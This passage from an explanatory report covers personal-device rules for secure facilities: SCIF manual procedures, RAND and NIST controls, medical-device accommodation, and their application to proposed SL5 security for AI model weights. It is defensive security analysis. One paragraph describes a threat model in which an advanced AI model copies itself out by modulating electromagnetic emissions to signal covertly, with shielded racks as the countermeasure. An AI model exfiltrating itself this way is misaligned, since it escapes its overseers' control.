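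Other rules may fill these gaps. The draft cites the SCIF manual, whose Chapter 10 covers portable devices, but does not specify whether that chapter is in the subset that applies. The NIST catalog has controls for mobile devices and for equipment the organization does not own. A separate Task Force document on staff vetting contains "operational safeguards", which might include device rules. The draft is also deliberately incomplete, because it focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

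A company that adopts the draft now should write the missing rule itself. It could ban personally owned devices, with or without a radio, from processing SL5-protected information or connecting to any system that holds it. Changing the terms in the SCIF manual isn't quite enough, because the draft replaces the words "Classified Information", while the ban in 10.B.1 refers to SCI.

#### Limiting how fast data can leave

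The draft also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit is meant to prevent the theft of weights even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attempt. It works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that people legitimately need. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the maximum rate.

One possible cap comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report in which the US research organization RAND introduced the five security levels. For SL4, the report suggests limiting total output to around 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 12,700 bits per second. RAND also warns that a thief may not need the full file, since a model can perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. It advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times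 smaller than the full file. A cap calculated from the full terabyte would then let the useful part out within two years, so the officer should calculate the cap from the smaller size.

Even a strict cap on network output would let an encryption key through in a fraction of a second. The cap also does not apply to a phone that photographs a screen, since nothing crosses the network. A facility therefore needs both device rules and output limits, because they protect against different losses.

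The cap also complicates checks at the door. Anything too large for it has to leave on encrypted physical media, so staff will sometimes have good reason to carry drives out. Guards then have to tell approved drives from employees' own, which is harder than enforcing a rule that no storage device leaves.

The draft's threat model also includes AI models that try to copy themselves out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an advanced model could modulate a computer's electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly. This would not require infecting the computer first, because the untrusted software is the model that the company is running on purpose. To limit the risk, the draft requires systems that process the most capable models to be kept in shielded racks with 100 decibels of attenuation, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. These racks would make a nearby phone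 much less useful as a radio receiver but would not affect its camera.

### What RAND and NIST recommend

RAND's 2024 report is more explicit about phones than the SL5 draft. Each security level in the RAND report includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect personal devices |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff keep sensitive data on the organization's devices |
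| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers; guests use a separate network; staff learn never to plug an untrusted cable or device into a work computer |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Personal phones stay off the company network or meet a policy similar to the one for work devices; guards regularly sweep data centers for unauthorized devices, perhaps monthly |
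| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | No laptops, phones or USB sticks inside or near the system that holds the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI |

RAND's SL3 rules mostly limit what a personal phone may connect to, while its SL4 rule bans the phone itself. The SL4 rule also names USB sticks, so it covers the storage devices that SC-15(3) leaves out. The rule doesn't define "near". One starting point would be the eight meters that Guri recommends to guard against ultrasound, though some radio channels reach much farther.

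One SL3 option is stricter about devices. It lets engineers run any code on the weights, with no limit on outputs, if they work on an isolated computer or network in a room that no electronic storage or other device may enter or leave. The device ban makes this freedom tolerable because people can carry out only what they remember or write down. RAND calls this approach promising for the most flexible work but expects it to be expensive and hard to scale. It also expects that checking people for hidden electronics may become harder over time.

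The report's use of "personal devices" is confusing. Its software update rules allow one week for updating personal devices at SL2 and three weeks for production systems. The contrast suggests that the term refers to the computers employees use every day, including company-issued ones. For devices that have nothing to do with work, the report uses "nonwork devices, such as personal phones". An officer who copies the update rule into company policy should change the wording, or employees may conclude that an updated personal laptop is acceptable.

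RAND describes its security levels as a way to calibrate security. They are not a compliance regime, so a company cannot violate SL4 the way it can violate a contract.

The techniques behind a model raise different security problems from its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to research methods and design know-how. These can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so a phone's microphone and camera pose a greater risk than its storage. At the top two levels, the measures include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and isolated facilities shielded against stray emissions.

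A phone ban also protects know-how less than it protects weights, because a researcher can't memorize a terabyte but may well remember the idea that made training twice as efficient. Participants in the RAND study rated threats from human sources, along with weaknesses in personnel and process, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. They worried about loose talk at conferences and social events, which a phone ban at the office doesn't prevent.

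NIST's draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson) contains no rule on personal devices. The draft was open for public comment until September 25, 2026, and private companies may use it voluntarily. It covers the computing environment of an AI data center and leaves the perimeter, building and personnel to a separate effort, where a phone rule would probably belong. It does recommend "zero trust", an approach in which every user and device has to prove its identity continuously. This applies to a phone that tries to join the network but not to one that records from someone's pocket.

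### How far developers have gone

The SL5 draft's acknowledgments list the chief information security officer of OpenAI and a deputy from Anthropic, with a warning that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the document. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading developers. So developers are helping to design and test the standard, but this does not show that they have adopted it, or that Anthropic or OpenAI bans phones from any particular room.

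Broader safety commitments are not a substitute for a site's own rules on personal devices. In 2024, RAND found that developers' voluntary policies on dangerous capabilities did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Such policies often specify the kind of attacker a model should be safe from, but even a firm promise to stop criminal gangs doesn't settle whether an employee may wear a smartwatch in the server room. A visitor or auditor will have to ask for the site's rule.

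The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that best practices at leading developers do not reach SL5, and predicts that they probably won't before AI research is largely automated. The institute runs the task force, so it has an interest in presenting the gap as large, but its judgment agrees with RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible for anyone.

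### The dispute over SCIF-like rules for AI research

A phone ban in a server room inconveniences a few technicians, but extending SCIF-like conditions to research offices would change the working day of most people who develop models. Security experts disagree about whether that extension would be worthwhile.

Supporters start from the threat of espionage. Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress calls for a national effort to reach SL5, including work on personnel and facilities, to protect AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues add that rival states would have strong reasons to steal from a developer close to automating its own research. Neither argument depends on a known case of a phone being used against an AI company. But many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states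 had never become public, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety.

A skeptic can answer that the same secrecy makes the threat hard to check, and that a company cannot weigh the burden of a rule against incidents it isn't allowed to hear about. The supporting documents are also less independent than they look. Sella Nevo was the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, co-wrote its report on algorithmic insights and wrote the Institute for Progress proposal. The SL5 draft takes its terminology from the 2024 report. This work drew on wide consultation, including interviews with 31 experts for the 2024 report, but an officer should not count the four documents as separate findings.

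Secure rooms could also help outside auditors. A developer may refuse to let an auditor examine its weights directly for fear that a copy will leave. In an isolated room like the one RAND describes, the auditor could run any test on the weights and leave with handwritten notes. But auditors who cannot bring their own laptops depend on equipment supplied by the company they are checking. It would help if they could send in their own code on inspected media, but the developer would still control the machine that runs it. Many audits need only the model's answers to questions and could use an ordinary controlled interface.

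The critics' main objection is lost productivity, and RAND's own work offers considerable support for it. Its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for research methods than for weights, because protecting ideas means restricting conversations and documents as well as servers. Their central principle, compartmentalization, reduces the number of people who know the whole picture, but it may also prevent chance exchanges in which one team solves another's problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for running trained models at SL5, recommends such centers mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, partly because of their limited connectivity and restricted physical access.

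Recruitment could suffer too. Under the SL5 draft, all staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, people in the middle tier of vetting report foreign contacts, and people in the top tier accept restrictions that apply after they leave. How to screen non-US citizens is still unresolved. A researcher with several job offers may well prefer a company that asks for none of this and lets them keep their phone.

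The draft makes the problem worse than necessary. It classes any office with access to the SL5 network as a Red Zone, which only people in the top tier may enter without an escort. The Task Force designed that tier for custodians of the weights. Taken literally, the draft requires every researcher who works in such an office to have either the most intrusive vetting or a constant escort. That would be expensive, and later versions will probably have to create an intermediate kind of room.

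Supporters reply that better design can recover much of the lost productivity. RAND argues that well-built interfaces let more people work with a model without being able to copy it. The SL5 draft permits rapid experiments on the wider network and reserves the strictest software controls for the Weight Enclaves. These measures make research easier, but staff must still work without their phones because the wider network is also inside Red Zones.

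The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what strict rules can achieve. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Either view would make SCIF-like offices a poor investment, and no public evidence resolves the disagreement.

A developer can set different rules for different parts of its company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organization that protects its weights at level 4 and its research methods at level 2. Such a company would ban phones around the weights but allow them at researchers' desks, which seems reasonable for most developers today. The case for a wider ban is stronger if a company decides that its methods are as valuable to a foreign state as its weights, and is also prepared to restrict its employees' travel and conversations.

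Timing matters less for a phone ban than for most of these measures. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so they need to start work on shielded buildings and secure chips years ahead. A phone ban needs only lockers, guards to enforce it and a memo to staff, so a company can build the rooms now and introduce the ban once they hold something that justifies it.

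## Deciding whether a device may enter the room

The accrediting official of a SCIF in the United States may admit some personal devices by following a procedure in Chapter 10 of the manual, although the Defense Department teaches its staff that no personal device may enter. An agency may still refuse devices that would pass this procedure. Medical devices have a separate procedure because an employee may need a hearing aid, for example, to do the job.

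### Rating a device and lowering its risk

The official starts with a risk assessment that must address every vulnerability and security concern. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center bases the risk rating on what the device can do, so the owner's seniority or clean record does not lower it.

| Risk level | What the device can do | Examples | How it may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Neither record nor transmit | Calculators, spell checkers, translators, receive-only pagers and radios, players with no storage, infrared mice and remote controls | With the accrediting official's approval, no mitigation needed |
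| Medium | Record or transmit, but someone can physically disable those features | Voice-only cell phones, tablets and other handheld computers, devices with modems, devices with microphones | With approval, after mitigation |
| High | Record or transmit, and mitigation is complicated or not yet possible | Anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, cameras, video and audio recorders, multi-function cell phones | With approval for official business, after mitigation has brought the risk down to low |

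Some of the examples are out of date. Tablets are on the medium-risk list, but almost every tablet now has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which are on the high-risk list. The safest approach is to rate a device by its riskiest function. If a device fits none of the examples, the accrediting official sets its risk level, jointly with the authorizing official for portable computers.

Ownership matters most for high-risk devices. The general rule in Chapter 10 allows any device in once mitigation has made it low-risk, but the paragraph on high-risk devices provides for approval only if the government or a contractor owns the device. A cautious official would conclude that a personal smartphone can never be allowed in. Another official could admit one after mitigation under the general rule, since the chapter does not explicitly ban personal high-risk devices inside the United States.

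An older sample table for agencies, *Portable Electronic Device (PED) Mitigation*, shows what mitigation used to involve. Someone had to cut the microphone wires in any device except a laptop, which got a plug in its external microphone socket instead. Metal tape at least three thousandths of an inch thick had to cover any infrared port. A simple cell phone could come in if its owner switched it off and took out the battery. Few of these methods suit a current phone, which usually has a sealed battery and several microphones soldered inside. Disabling all the microphones could easily destroy the phone.

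An agency that admits medium- or high-risk devices must also run a mitigation program. It needs a formal approval process, initial and annual training for device owners, and a document listing each device with its permitted uses, mitigations and remaining risk. Owners sign an agreement that lets the government seize and examine the device. Refusing devices and providing lockers for them is much less work, which probably explains many refusals better than any particular fear about the device.

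### Radio transmitters and approvals from other agencies

A device with a radio transmitter needs approval from the accrediting official and, as required, from the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, a specialist in stray signals from electronic equipment. The specialist is involved because a transmitter near classified equipment may pick up that equipment's faint emissions and carry them farther than they would travel alone, even if nobody uses the transmitter to send anything secret.

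One agency's approval does not bind another. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center states that decisions to admit devices are "not reciprocal", so a contractor who works for two agencies may need two approvals for the same tablet. A separate decision makes some sense because the second agency did not watch the technician remove the microphone, its room may contain different equipment, and its own head is responsible for any loss.

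### Why Defense Department staff learn a stricter rule

The Department of Defense's *SCI and SCIFs* (2022), part of an annual security course, tells staff that "No personal portable electronic devices (PEDs) are allowed in a SCIF." Even a government-owned device needs express authorization. The ban on personal devices does not contradict Chapter 10, which allows officials to admit devices but gives nobody a right to bring one in. An agency head who never sets up a mitigation program has effectively refused everything above low risk.

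The course also has to work for a very large audience, and a flat ban is easier to remember than three risk levels. Defense Department staff should follow the ban unless their security officer tells them otherwise, but officials at other agencies should not cite it as the national rule.

In 2018, the Pentagon banned most personal electronics from its secure areas in a memo that largely clarified existing practice and called for stricter compliance (Baldor, *AP report*, 2018). The ban covered laptops, tablets, phones, smartwatches and other portable devices that can transmit wirelessly and have their own power source. Staff had to switch them off and leave them in containers outside. Senior officials could get approval for some government-issued devices if the camera, microphone and wireless could be disabled, but no one could get an exception for a personal phone. Nextgov's *Pentagon Bans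 Personal Devices from Classified Areas* (2018) reports that the Pentagon began reconsidering its policy after the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' activity that revealed the locations of military bases.

The ban applied only to secure areas, so the more than 25,000 people who worked in the building could still use their phones in common areas and in offices with no classified information. Many of them needed their phones for family emergencies. The memo also did not cover devices with minimal storage and transmission, such as car key fobs.

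The two news accounts differ about fitness trackers. Baldor reports that the memo did not cover trackers without wireless technology or microphones, while Nextgov describes the exempt trackers as having no camera, microphone or internet connection. A tracker that uses only Bluetooth would be exempt under Nextgov's description but not Baldor's, so a security officer would need to check the memo itself.

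A current local list is stricter than Chapter 10 on at least one device. It bans satellite radios, although Chapter 10 would put one that only receives at low risk. The list, *Prohibited Items*, is published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, and covers a facility of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. The other banned items include phones, laptops, Apple Watches, USB drives, wireless earbuds, AirTags and fitness rings.

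Some government device policies do not apply to SCIFs. CNSS's *Use of Mobile Devices within Secure Spaces* (2017), a directive from the committee that sets policy for national security computer systems, covers mobile devices in other secure rooms, whoever owns them. It expressly excludes SCIFs and the similar facilities for special access programs, so an officer cannot use it as grounds to admit or refuse a phone at the door of a SCIF.

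### SCIFs abroad and devices that have traveled

The ban on personal devices in SCIFs outside the United States applies even to low-risk ones. An analyst's own pocket calculator could be acceptable in Virginia but not in Germany. The head of an intelligence agency may waive the restrictions on devices abroad if there is a defined mission need, a fixed period and a statement of the remaining risk. This waiver is probably meant for official devices. The waiver paragraph does not specify who must own the device, but another paragraph prohibits personal devices abroad outright and makes exceptions for government and contractor ones.

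The stricter rule probably exists because an intelligence service can tamper with devices most easily in its own country, where hotels, phone networks and customs officers may help it. The same concern explains the rule against readmitting a device that its owner left unattended abroad. That rule also covers any other loss of physical control.

This rule applies to every portable device, including government laptops and low-risk gadgets. It has no time limit, and no inspection restores the device's eligibility. The rule therefore permanently bars a phone that spent an hour in a hotel safe or that a border officer took into another room. The manual uses the word "reintroduced", which could be read to exclude devices that had never been in a SCIF before the trip. Excluding them would make little sense as security, since someone could tamper with them just as easily.

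### Medical devices

Agencies used to treat many medical devices like other electronics. ATARC's *How to Enable the Secure Workforce of the Future* (2024), a paper by a working group on government technology, reports that organizations commonly banned them from secure spaces. The paper warns of health risks, poorer performance and legal liability when employees must give up prescribed devices. It adds that military veterans have substantially increased the number of hearing aids in the workforce.

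The manual requires decisions on medical devices to comply with the Rehabilitation Act, which obliges federal agencies to make reasonable accommodations for employees with disabilities. *Electronic Medical Devices* (ICD 124), an April 2024 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out the detailed procedure. It directs intelligence agencies to make "every reasonable effort" to permit such devices in SCIFs. To qualify, a device must be cleared or approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and be able to acquire, transmit, receive or store data. Devices sold over the counter generally do not need a doctor's note.

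The owner still needs approval before bringing the device in for the first time. At least two officials review the request, one from security and one who understands accessibility. They consider the effect on the user and the mission, what the device can do, what protection the room already has, and whether another agency has approved the same device. The agency must answer within 30 days, or sooner if the request is urgent, for example because of surgery. An approval normally lasts at least a year, but a change in the device's capabilities requires a new request. A software update that added a recording function would presumably require one.

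ICD 124 allows the head of the agency to accept the risk of a medical device in writing, so the device, unlike other devices, does not have to reach low risk before it enters. Agencies must also accept one another's approvals of medical devices as far as practical, whereas their decisions on other devices do not carry over.

If the agency refuses, it must explain the risks and its reasoning in terms that a person without technical training can understand. It must also give the owner unclassified information to show a doctor. The owner can appeal once, to the head of the agency or a senior official from an office that took no part in the refusal. The answer is due within 15 days. Someone who wants to bring in a phone has no comparable right.

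#### The technical review and the problem of Bluetooth

The Department of Commerce's *Medical Device Registration Form* (2023) asks for the device's make and model, when the owner will use it, whether it has Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or cellular capability, and whether it communicates with a doctor's office. Department of Energy staff must inspect a medical device before it enters a SCIF or certain other secure areas, according to the department's *Medical Device Review Worksheet* (2024).

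Bluetooth is difficult because turning it off, the usual mitigation, may defeat the purpose of the device. But a hearing aid, which can't work without its microphone, can often do without Bluetooth, which mainly streams calls and music and lets the owner adjust settings from a phone. Most hearing aids still amplify sound with Bluetooth off.

A continuous glucose monitor is harder to accommodate. Its sensor typically sends readings by Bluetooth to a phone, which sounds an alarm if blood sugar falls dangerously low. Turning off the radio, or leaving the phone in a locker, disables the alarm. Some monitors work with a dedicated receiver that has no camera or cellular connection, and ICD 124 allows an agency to supply a device that meets its security requirements. The receiver would still need a review, and the sensor would still transmit inside the room.

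The limited areas at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, are secure but not necessarily SCIFs. The laboratory's *Medically Necessary Devices* allows a Bluetooth hearing aid in these areas only if the aid's ability to transmit or record can be disabled. Accessories that pair with the aid do not count as medically necessary.

Two Air Force commands adopted more flexible rules for breast pumps with Bluetooth. Air Combat Command (2021) let local security officials approve the pumps for SCI facilities. Air Force Materiel Command's *Policy on Bluetooth Enabled Breast Pumps in AFMC Secure Space* (2021) allows the pump inside but not the phone that pairs with it, and requires the user to turn Bluetooth off if that is technically feasible. The same rules would suit most hearing aids, but not a glucose monitor that relies on the phone for its alarms.

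#### Whether the medical rules survived 2025

ICD 124 became harder to rely on in January 2025. One of the authorities it cites is Executive Order 14035, on diversity and accessibility in the federal workforce. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an amendment to a different directive, new executive orders that month repealed Executive Order 14035. ICD 124 also puts the intelligence community's diversity chief in charge of carrying it out, and one of the new orders was about ending government diversity programs.

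The directive nevertheless appears to be in force. FAS notes that two related directives, on diversity and on gender identity, were withdrawn in January 2025, but it still lists ICD 124 without such a note. It also lists a directive on employing people with disabilities that was amended in March 2025, which suggests that the government revised its policy in this area without abandoning it. An executive order cannot repeal the Rehabilitation Act, which is a statute, so an employee can still request an accommodation, though it may be less clear who supervises the agencies' decisions.

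AI companies that copy SCIF rules also need to copy the procedure for approving medical devices. The SL5 draft's control SC-15(3) bars wireless devices and microphones from Red Zones, and a Bluetooth hearing aid is a wireless device with a microphone. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires private employers in the United States to accommodate employees with disabilities. A company that applied the control literally could face a legal dispute with a researcher over a device that poses little risk to its model weights.

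### What the reported 2025 revision changes about shielding

Stolley and colleagues report that the 2025 revision of ICD 705 requires radio shielding to be built into the walls, ceilings and doors of every SCIF, and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. Their list of TEMPEST measures includes shielded cables, power-line filters and honeycomb steel panels on all sides of the room. If every SCIF must block radio signals, an official might reasonably ask whether phones still need to stay outside.

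The public official texts do not contain the change the law firm describes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's version of ICD 705 is the 2010 directive with a technical amendment about the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's responsibilities. The 2020 manual already had a TEMPEST checklist and a role for TEMPEST specialists, so TEMPEST was not new in 2025. The law firm may have seen requirements that are not public or treated a compliance deadline as a new standard.

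A facility should follow version 1.5.1 and any extra requirements from the agency it works for. Cushman & Wakefield reports that individual programs and sponsors increasingly set the expectations, and that the coming revision may apply to rooms that are already accredited. A company planning a new SCIF might sensibly include shielding anyway, because adding it later means opening the walls.

Even perfect shielding would not make a phone safe to admit, because the phone could still record sound and images and store them. Eight hours of speech, compressed to 16,000 bits per second, takes up about 58 megabytes. A phone could record a whole working day in a shielded room and, once outside, upload the recording in about nine seconds at 50 megabits per second.

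Shielding is more useful for a device that transmits but stores almost nothing. If the main concern about a hearing aid is that someone outside could pick up its Bluetooth signal, a shielded room largely removes that concern. ICD 124 requires reviewers to consider, among other factors, the protection a room already offers, so shielding could properly help a hearing aid get approval even though it should not help a phone.

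### Five devices at the door

Suppose five employees arrive at a SCIF in the United States whose agency follows Chapter 10 and has added no bans of its own.

A basic calculator is on the low-risk list, so the official can admit it without mitigation once the assessment confirms that it has no hidden features. If a graphing calculator has a USB port and memory for files, the official should refuse it and offer a basic model, because USB connections and data storage are both on the manual's list of restricted technologies.

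A smartwatch is high-risk because it has Bluetooth and usually a microphone, storage and Wi-Fi. Removing those parts would probably ruin a sealed watch, so the official should refuse it.

The Department of Defense's 2016 memo *Use of Wearable Devices DoD Accredited Spaces* allows some wearable fitness devices in accredited spaces, subject to inspection, but lets local security authorities keep restrictions in certain spaces. It does not bind other agencies. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, the device must be primarily for fitness or sleep tracking, and all its wireless functions except Bluetooth must be off. A simple fitness band might therefore qualify in a Defense Department space that follows the memo, but a watch that takes calls and runs apps is much less likely to.

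Even if the FDA has cleared the watch's heart-monitoring feature, ICD 124 excludes personal fitness devices from its definition of medical devices. An agency can still approve one as an accommodation or on a medical provider's written recommendation. The employee should request approval through the medical procedure and leave the watch outside until the agency decides.

The official should also refuse a phone in airplane mode. A smartphone is a multi-function cell phone and therefore high-risk. Airplane mode is only a software setting, and it leaves the camera, microphone and storage working. Switching the phone off completely would be better, but nobody at the door can easily tell whether it stays off, so the phone still goes in a locker.

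**A personal laptop** is the hardest of the five cases. A technician could remove its wireless card, camera and microphone, which no one can do with most phones. But the laptop could still store whatever its owner typed, and low-risk devices are supposed to have no ability to record. Under a strict reading of that rule, no working laptop could qualify. However, 10.B.1 allows personal devices to connect to unclassified systems under certain conditions, so its drafters must have expected some capable devices to be allowed into the room.

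An official could therefore admit a modified personal laptop if there were a real mission need and the assessment showed that the remaining risk was low. Such a need will be rare, because the agency can lend the employee a laptop. The official should refuse the personal laptop unless the employee can explain why an agency laptop would not work.

An employee who uses a **Bluetooth hearing aid** should apply before the first visit and give the make and model. If the Bluetooth can be turned off and the device stores no sound, the reviewers should approve it on the condition that the Bluetooth stays off and the paired phone stays outside. If the Bluetooth can't be turned off, the reviewers should consider, before refusing, the room's shielding, a substitute hearing aid, and whether the head of the agency could accept the risk. During the review, the agency should try to arrange for the employee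 to work somewhere the hearing aid is already acceptable.

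## Deciding whether a personal device may connect to an unclassified system

Someone with permission to bring a personal laptop into a SCIF may also want to connect it to the room's unclassified network, perhaps to fetch a file. The connection can put classified information at risk even though nothing on that network is supposed to be classified. An unclassified computer's microphone can pick up classified talk at the next desk, its camera can capture a classified screen, and the recording can leave the facility over the network's outside line.

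Desk phones posed the same problem before laptops did. A desk phone can leak room sound onto its wiring while the handset is down, because of its design or a fault. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center therefore treats any phone that isn't an approved type as leaking until specialists have tested it. It also bans speakerphones on unclassified lines in SCIFs unless the accrediting official makes an exception. A laptop is harder to trust than a desk phone because it also has a camera, and outsiders can more easily change its software.

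A cable that runs past a classified computer can pick up its stray signals and carry them out of the building, so unclassified phone lines must stay physically separate from classified equipment.

### Applying the two conditions

Of the two conditions in 10.B.1, physical disconnection of the radio and the authorizing official's approval, it makes sense to check the hardware first.

The manual does not define "physically disconnected", but the ordinary meaning is that someone has broken the link between the radio and the rest of the device. Airplane mode is a software setting that leaves the transmitter, antenna and power supply in place. The owner can turn it off in a second, and malware with enough control of the phone may be able to do so without changing the icon on the screen. Many phones also allow Wi-Fi and Bluetooth to stay on in airplane mode.

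The manual gives no examples of devices that pass, so the next two judgments are inferences from its wording.

A laptop with a removable wireless card might pass. In many laptops, one card handles both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. A technician can open the case, unplug the antenna leads and take out the card, and the laptop will still work over a network cable. The technician should also look for a second card for mobile data and make sure the owner has no USB wireless adapter, which would restore wireless access. Many thin laptops have the wireless chip soldered to the main board, and these would probably fail.

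A phone with built-in radios can almost never pass. It usually has separate radios for mobile calls, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and contactless payment, typically soldered to the same board as the processor. Removing them all would probably destroy the phone. A few specialist phones with removable modems may be exceptions.

Hardware switches are harder to judge. On some laptops, the switch cuts power to the wireless card, which arguably disconnects it, but on others a switch that looks the same only signals the software to turn the radio off. Even if the switch cuts the power, the owner could turn the radio back on without being noticed, so an official could reasonably insist on removing the card.

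For the second condition, 10.B.1 gives the authorizing official no criteria, but Chapter 11 of the manual offers a starting point. It requires staff to protect unclassified systems against hardware or software manipulation that could compromise data. A personal laptop is hardware that nobody at the facility manages. An official who approves one should be able to explain why connecting it doesn't weaken that protection, and will usually find it easier to offer a computer the facility manages.

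### How NIST's rule for mobile devices differs

Classified facilities that are not SCIFs may use a different rule. Control AC-19(4) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) covers unclassified mobile devices in buildings with classified systems. Aerospace Corporation's *AC-19(4)* reproduces its wording. The table compares the control with Chapter 10 of the SCIF manual.

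| Point | AC-19(4) | Chapter 10 of the SCIF manual |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Unclassified mobile devices, whoever owns them | 10.B.1 covers personally owned devices; other paragraphs cover the rest |
| Places | Any facility with a system that handles classified information | SCIFs |
| Use inside | Banned unless the authorizing official specifically permits it | The accrediting official decides on entry after a risk assessment |
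| Connecting to a classified system | Banned | No permission for personal devices, which may not process SCI |
| Connecting to an unclassified system | Needs the authorizing official's approval | Needs the same approval, plus physical disconnection of wireless |
| Wireless | No use of modems or wireless interfaces | Wireless must be physically disconnected before a personal device connects |
| Inspection | Random reviews of the device and its contents | Owners of devices in a mitigation program agree to seizure and examination |

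The two rules differ most on wireless. AC-19(4) bans the use of a radio anywhere in the facility, even if the device never connects to anything. But it bans only use, so on a literal reading a person can comply by switching the radio off. A phone in airplane mode could therefore satisfy the wireless clause of AC-19(4) and still fail 10.B.1, the SCIF rule. AC-19(4) applies in more situations, but 10.B.1 is much harder to evade when someone wants to connect a device. An officer whose facility falls under both should apply the stricter requirement on each point.

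It is also slightly unclear whether AC-19(4) covers laptops. NIST's definition, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-19 Mappings*, includes any computing device that one person can easily carry, has storage and its own power source, and can operate without a physical connection. A laptop meets all these criteria, but NIST's examples are smartphones and tablets, and it compares the abilities of mobile devices with those of "notebook/desktop systems", which suggests that notebooks are a separate category. A facility that adopts the control should add the word "laptops".

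An organization can follow the NIST catalog without adopting AC-19(4). NIST groups its controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. CSF Tools' *AC-19(4)*, a web reference to the catalog, does not list the control in any baseline. An AI company that wants the control must select it deliberately and replace "classified information" with its own term for what it protects, because otherwise the control would not apply to any of its rooms.

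#### Devices the organization does not own

Unlike AC-19(4), the NIST control AC-20 depends on who owns the device. It covers "external systems", whose security the organization cannot directly control. NIST's commentary, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-20*, includes personally owned devices in this group. AC-20 doesn't require classified information to be nearby, so an ordinary office can use it.

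According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE*, AC-20 lets an organization set terms for using external systems, specify the security measures it expects on them, or do both. Alternatively, the organization can ban certain types of external system. For example, a company could let staff read the canteen menu on their own phones but ban all personal devices from the network where engineers write training code.

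The enhancement AC-20(1), which is in the moderate and high baselines, makes the first approach more demanding. According to Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the controls, an organization can meet it by verifying that the external system has the required security measures, or by keeping an approved connection or processing agreement with the organization that hosts the system. Such an agreement suits a supplier's data center better than a visitor's laptop. To verify a personal laptop, someone would have to check its updates, disk encryption and installed software. The owner may not agree to that, and could install new software soon after the check.

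A system owner can also refuse or restrict a device that the organization permits. NIST's commentary on AC-19 describes an organization that allows mobile devices on its network while the owner of one system refuses them or adds restrictions. The owner of a server in a secure room can therefore turn down a laptop that company policy allows elsewhere.

### Safeguards for the unclassified system itself

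Officials must also protect the unclassified system against threats unrelated to personal devices. The safeguards in Chapter 11 address these threats and help explain what protections a personal laptop could undo.

The first concern is that an outsider could remotely turn on a microphone or extract recordings, so any unclassified computer equipment with audio features needs protection against both. The simplest protection is to buy desktop computers without microphones. If a visitor then connects a laptop with a working microphone, the network includes a machine that can pick up sound in the room and whose settings the visitor controls.

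Cameras used for unclassified video calls must be switched off and disconnected when not in use, and they must have a clearly visible indicator that they are recording or transmitting. Staff can unplug a separate webcam after a call. A laptop's built-in camera stays connected even with tape over the lens, and staff would have to open the case to disconnect it.

The accrediting official, the TEMPEST specialist and whoever approves the computer systems must all approve wireless equipment before it enters the room. With those approvals, a SCIF may have an unclassified Wi-Fi network. A personal device still could not use it, because 10.B.1 requires the device to have no connected radio. A personal laptop could therefore connect only by cable, if at all.

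As far as possible, all telecommunications cables should enter the SCIF through a single opening where people can inspect them. Staff must then label every cable with its precise use. They remove unused metal conductors or, if that is not feasible, strip them, bind them together and ground them. They uncouple, cap and label unused optical fiber. An eavesdropper could use a forgotten wire to get information out of the room, and complete labels make an unexplained addition easy to notice. Anyone who sees an unlabeled cable between a visitor's laptop and a wall socket should ask about it.

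People who install or repair unclassified systems in a SCIF need the right clearance or a constant escort. The escort must be an American with SCI access who understands the technology, so that they can tell a diagnostic test from a file copy. The facility must also document any remote maintenance capability and list the outside connections of its building systems, such as lighting controls and backup power.

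The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that these measures may not satisfy the separate requirements for computer security or TEMPEST. An authorizing official can therefore refuse to let a laptop connect even if the connection would comply with Chapter 11.

### A visiting engineer's request

Suppose an unclassified file server in a SCIF near Washington keeps crashing, and the supplier sends an engineer to find out why. The engineer has the diagnostic tools on a personal laptop and wants to connect it to the unclassified network for an afternoon.

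The security officer should first ask who owns the laptop. Here the engineer bought it, so 10.B.1 applies. If it belonged to the supplier, 10.B.1 would not cover it, though the authorizing official could still refuse the connection.

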